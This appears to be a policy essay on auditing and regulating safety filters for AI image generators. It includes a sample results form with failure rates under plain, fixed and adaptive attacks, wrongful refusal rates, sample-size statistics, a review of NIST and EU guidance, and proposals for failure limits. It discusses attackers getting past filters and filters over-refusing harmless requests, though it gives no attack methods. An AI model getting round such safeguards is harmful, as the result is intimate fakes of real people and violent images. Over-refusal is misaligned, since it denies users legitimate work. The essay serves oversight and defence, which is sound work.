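| Filter version and test dates | build 118, tested 2–13 November 2026 |
| Policy | version 7; definition of a failure fixed on 26 October |
| Unit | one request that returns one picture |
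| Plain requests | 2,000, by staff who did not build the filter |
| Fixed attacks | 2,000, from a private set that the filter team has not seen |
| Adaptive attacks | outside firm; 2,000 requests per category to search, then 500 new prompts using the best approaches |
| Filters off | 1,140 of the 2,000 plain requests (57%) gave a forbidden picture |
| Judge | AI model; people confirmed every failure it found |
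| Judge's recall | 184 of 200 violations, 92% (87% to 95%) |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 6 of 400 harmless pictures, 1.5% (0.7% to 3.2%) |
| Labellers' agreement | kappa 0.68 |
| No verdict from the judge | 11 pictures, all of which people then labelled |

The next table shows the failures, which are forbidden pictures that reached the tester. Each category had 500 requests of each kind, and the brackets show 95% intervals.

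| Category | Plain requests | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate images of real people | 0 (under 0.6%) | 2, or 0.4% (0.1% to 1.4%) | 12, or 2.4% (1.4% to 4.1%) |
| Other sexual content | 1, or 0.2% (0.04% to 1.1%) | 4, or 0.8% (0.3% to 2.0%) | 21, or 4.2% (2.8% to 6.3%) |
| Graphic violence | 3, or 0.6% (0.2% to 1.7%) | 9, or 1.8% (0.9% to 3.4%) | 45, or 9.0% (6.8% to 11.8%) |
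| Extremist propaganda | 0 (under 0.6%) | 3, or 0.6% (0.2% to 1.7%) | 17, or 3.4% (2.1% to 5.4%) |
| All | 4, or 0.2% (0.08% to 0.5%) | 18, or 0.9% (0.6% to 1.4%) | 95, or 4.8% (3.9% to 5.8%) |

The last table shows harmless requests that build 118 refused at the same setting.

| Harmless requests | Requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, drawn at random from a week's traffic | 20,000 | 64, or 0.32% (0.25% to 0.41%) |
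| Borderline, near intimate images of real people | 500 | 90, or 18.0% (14.9% to 21.6%) |
| Borderline, near other sexual content | 500 | 60, or 12.0% (9.4% to 15.1%) |
| Borderline, near graphic violence | 500 | 45, or 9.0% (6.8% to 11.8%) |
| Borderline, near extremist propaganda | 500 | 34, or 6.8% (4.9% to 9.4%) |

Different readers would use different cells. A swimwear shop would look at the 18% and probably ask for another setting. A games company would notice that violence is the weakest category under attack. Someone planning to run the model without its filters would need the 57%. If the service handles 50 million harmless requests a week, a false-positive rate of 0.32% means about 160,000 wrongful refusals.

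Readers can also use the form to correct its figures. Dividing the 18 confirmed failures on fixed attacks by the judge's 92% recall gives an estimated total of about 20, so the judge's misses matter little here. The intervals for adaptive attacks are too narrow, as they would be for White Circle's results, but readers can allow for that because the form describes how the outside firm made its prompts.

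### What general guidance already asks for

Governments have published a good deal of advice on testing AI models, and much of it fits image filters. From January to March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments on AI 800-2, a draft guide to evaluating language models and AI agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the voluntary guidance covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. ExecutiveGov reports that the draft asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims.

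A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, is more useful on the statistics. NIST used the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks to compare ways of measuring uncertainty. A model's score on the exact questions in a benchmark is different from its expected score on all questions of that kind, which is harder to estimate. Likewise, a developer may know almost exactly how its filter does on 3,112 fixed prompts and still be unsure how it would do on another 3,112 of the same kind.

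*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the EU, the US, the UK, Japan and Kenya. It recommends checking automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample, calculating beforehand how many items a test needs (power analysis), and keeping test items private.

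NAAIMES also separates how a tester gets a model's answers from how the tester scores them. Scoring should always be the same for every model, but the prompts may differ when the aim is to find out what a model can do. By that standard, White Circle's adaptive prompts can differ between services, as long as one judge scores all the pictures by the same criteria. However, the guidance mostly covers capability tests and excludes both attacks on safeguards and tests of refusals.

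NIST's latest draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method that an organisation can use to design its own assessment of any kind of AI system. That flexibility suits a company testing its own product, but it doesn't help anyone compare two companies that have designed different tests.

The EU's guidance covers safeguards most extensively. Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models should test their safeguards "under adversarial pressure". Its examples of sound method include large enough samples, statistical power, reruns under different conditions, and either blinding the people who label results or reporting their agreement. Testers should also get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which they need to measure a rate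 with the filters off.

The Code lists three things to consider when assessing how well safeguards work: whether they work as planned, whether people have got round them, and whether they may stop working. It doesn't list refusals of harmless requests, so a provider could follow this part of the Code with a filter that blocks every picture of a person.

Few image filters fall under the safety chapter. An image generator trained with more than 10²³ computing operations usually counts as a general-purpose model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But the chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many. In a statement published with the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15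 providers.

Even those providers may not have to report on nudity filters. The European Commission names CSAM and non-consensual intimate images as examples for providers to consider when they list possible risks, but the four risks that every provider must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code is also voluntary, and providers may show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

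### How many prompts an audit needs

Turned round, the 3/n rule for tests with no failures gives the number of independent prompts needed to claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p

A test with no failures needs at least 299 prompts to support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is under 1%, and 2,995 prompts to support a claim of under 0.1%. A larger test can support the same claims even if it finds a few failures.

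| Failures found | Prompts needed for "under 1%" | Prompts needed for "under 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 1,050 | about 10,500 |

These numbers apply to each claim separately. OpenAI's test of Images 2.5 covered nine policy areas, so 300 prompts in each would total 2,700. That is fewer than the roughly 3,100 it seems to have used, of which only about 39 concerned extremism. Spreading the prompts evenly would make the results for the least-tested areas more precise without adding prompts.

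Repeating prompts is a poor substitute for writing more of them. Suppose a tester sends 300 prompts ten times each and sees no failures in 3,000 attempts. If attempts at the same prompt have a correlation of r, the 3,000 attempts are worth only

3,000 / (1 + 9r)

independent ones. With r at 0.3, that is about 810, and the claim weakens from under 0.1% to under about 0.4%. If each prompt always gives the same result, the test is worth 300 attempts.

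The smallest test that can support a claim will also often fail services that meet it. The table shows how often a service would pass each of two tests for "under 1%", depending on its true failure rate.

| True failure rate | Passes with 300 prompts and no failures | Passes with 1,050 prompts and at most 5 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 57% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |

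A service with a true rate of exactly 1% passes either test one time in twenty. But a service with a true rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the claimed limit, fails the short test nearly half the time, so a company facing a fine would have good reason to pay for the longer one.

Comparing two versions takes even more prompts. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a failure rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 prompts per version if each is tested on a different set. Sending both versions the same prompts can reduce that number if they tend to fail on the same ones, but OpenAI's two Images models apparently did not tend to do so.

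### From a standard form to a maximum rate

The least demanding requirement a regulator could impose is a standard reporting form, with fixed formulas and the same fields for every provider. The EU's Digital Services Act shows why the formulas matter. Providers report precision and recall on a template that doesn't define either, so nobody can compare their figures. A shared form also removes the disadvantage of reporting first, but companies would still produce the figures themselves.

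A regulator could check those figures if the company kept the prompts, pictures, judge's verdicts and filter version for some years and handed them over on request. The European Commission's Code sets a retention period of at least ten years for its documentation. It also asks for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more on request. Five samples are enough to show an inspector what the test looked like, but too few to measure the judge's error rate. If the judge were wrong about 10% of pictures, there would be a 59% chance that it judged all five samples correctly.

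An inspector could instead draw 300 pictures at random from those the judge had cleared and have new people label them. If none were violations, then probably fewer than 1% of all the cleared pictures were. But in OpenAI's April test of Images 2.0, the judge cleared 2,427 pictures. One percent of those is 24, almost as many as the 27 failures OpenAI counted, though the filters would presumably have caught some of the 24. CSAM needs a separate arrangement because nobody may keep the pictures without legal authority.

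A regulator that doesn't trust the company's prompts could have an independent body write different ones and keep them secret. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July 2026, already does something similar for other kinds of model. Volunteers submit models for testing on unseen data in an environment that NIST controls. The first tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

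Prompts used to test a closed image service must be sent to the company's servers and end up in its logs, a problem this design avoids. The European Commission's Code bars providers from undermining outside tests by storing or analysing their inputs and outputs without the testers' express permission. A testing body could also send some prompts through ordinary accounts and replace a third of the set each year. If the failure rate fell on the old prompts but not on the new ones, the company would probably have tuned its filter to the test.

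A retest after every filter change would be an even heavier requirement. The Code requires something close to it for the largest models. A provider that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier safety case must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. The updated report must include a changelog with a version number and a date. A full retest after every change would be unworkable for filters that change weekly. A careless version of the rule would also produce false alarms, because a weekly comparison that flags differences at the usual 5% level would flag two or three harmless changes a year.

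The most demanding requirement is a maximum failure rate, and it would work only with a fixed test. The regulator would also need to limit refusals of ordinary requests at the same filter threshold, because otherwise a company could comply by refusing nearly everything.

### Four objections

Published thresholds help attackers, so the form omits them and instead lists the name of the setting and the error rates at that setting. An inspector could see the underlying scores in confidence. Results by category are a harder case, because an attacker who reads that a filter fails most often on violence knows where to start. But OpenAI already publishes failure rates for nine policy areas. Testers can also withhold some material and still report their results. Kharlapenko and colleagues withhold their criteria for hate and suicide because of the higher risk of misuse, but they report how often each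 service failed in both categories.

Some companies will certainly game any target, but the form makes the easiest tricks visible. Padding a test with weak prompts lowers the failure rate with the filters off as well as on. Refusing everything raises the refusal rate on harmless requests, and a lenient judge has low recall. The form would not reveal subtler distortions. NAAIMES warns that automated scoring favours whatever a machine can score easily. A judge can recognise bare skin more reliably than it can decide whether the person is real and identifiable, so a company might get very good at blocking nudity in general and learn little about how well it blocks fake nudes of real people.

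The burden on small firms is a problem, though probably a smaller one than it looks. Labelling 2,000 pictures three times each, at a guessed 20 seconds per label, takes about 33 hours. A firm that uses another company's generator at its default setting could rely on that company's report, and would need its own test only if it changed the setting or added a filter. The European Commission's Code lets smaller companies provide less detail and ask the AI Office for help with outside testing.

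Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake, because undressing apps are often small and few of the Hugging Face tools that AI Forensics examined had any filter. A regulator could ask the provider of every tool that edits photographs of people to test it with 300 plain requests, and require the full form only from services with many users.

Filters change weekly, so a report that covers only one build is out of date when it appears. To meet this last objection, a developer could run a short test on every build and compare the result with the last fully tested build, rather than with the previous week's. It could then publish a full report every six months and a dated note whenever a build did noticeably worse. OpenAI already issues dated updates for its language models, including an addendum of 29 October 2026 to the system card for GPT-6 Luna.

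### Whether to set a maximum

Those who prefer disclosure without a maximum rate can argue that the measurements are still immature. White Circle's labellers agreed so little about hate that whether a service met a legal limit on hateful pictures would depend partly on who did the labelling. A year or two of reports using the same form would show what rates good services achieve, and a regulator could then set a limit.

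Penalties also change how companies test. A company that only has to publish its results has some reason to look hard for failures, because its customers and engineers learn from them. If failures can lead to a fine, the company benefits from a judge that misses them. A rule that sets a maximum rate therefore needs an outside tester from the start, while a disclosure rule can begin with the company's own tests and occasional inspections.

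The argument for a maximum failure rate is that disclosure alone may not protect the people harmed. It works mainly by letting customers choose a better service, but the woman in a fake nude is usually not the customer. The person who made the picture may have picked the tool because its filter was weak, and published failure rates would help him find it. Publishing rates alone also puts no pressure on a company that doesn't mind looking bad.

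The measurement problems are also much smaller for some content. It is fairly clear whether a picture shows a particular adult volunteer naked, and testers can lawfully check this with the volunteer's consent. A low failure rate on plain requests is clearly achievable, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all declined the prompts that Reuters sent them. A 1% limit on failures for plain requests for nude pictures of real people could be tested with 1,050 prompts, allowing at most five failures. A service with a true failure rate of 0.2% would pass about 98% of the time. If Grok failed as often as it did in Reuters' second batch, 67% of the time, it would reach its sixth failure after about nine prompts.

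A limit that narrow doesn't measure how well a filter resists skilled attackers. Extending it to adaptive attacks would be much harder to justify, because the result depends on the attacker's budget and would change with every new method. For those attacks, and for categories such as hate and violence where the labels are unreliable, publication and inspection are the better option for now. A regulator could introduce the limit on plain requests and the wider disclosure at the same time, since both use the same form and the same testers.
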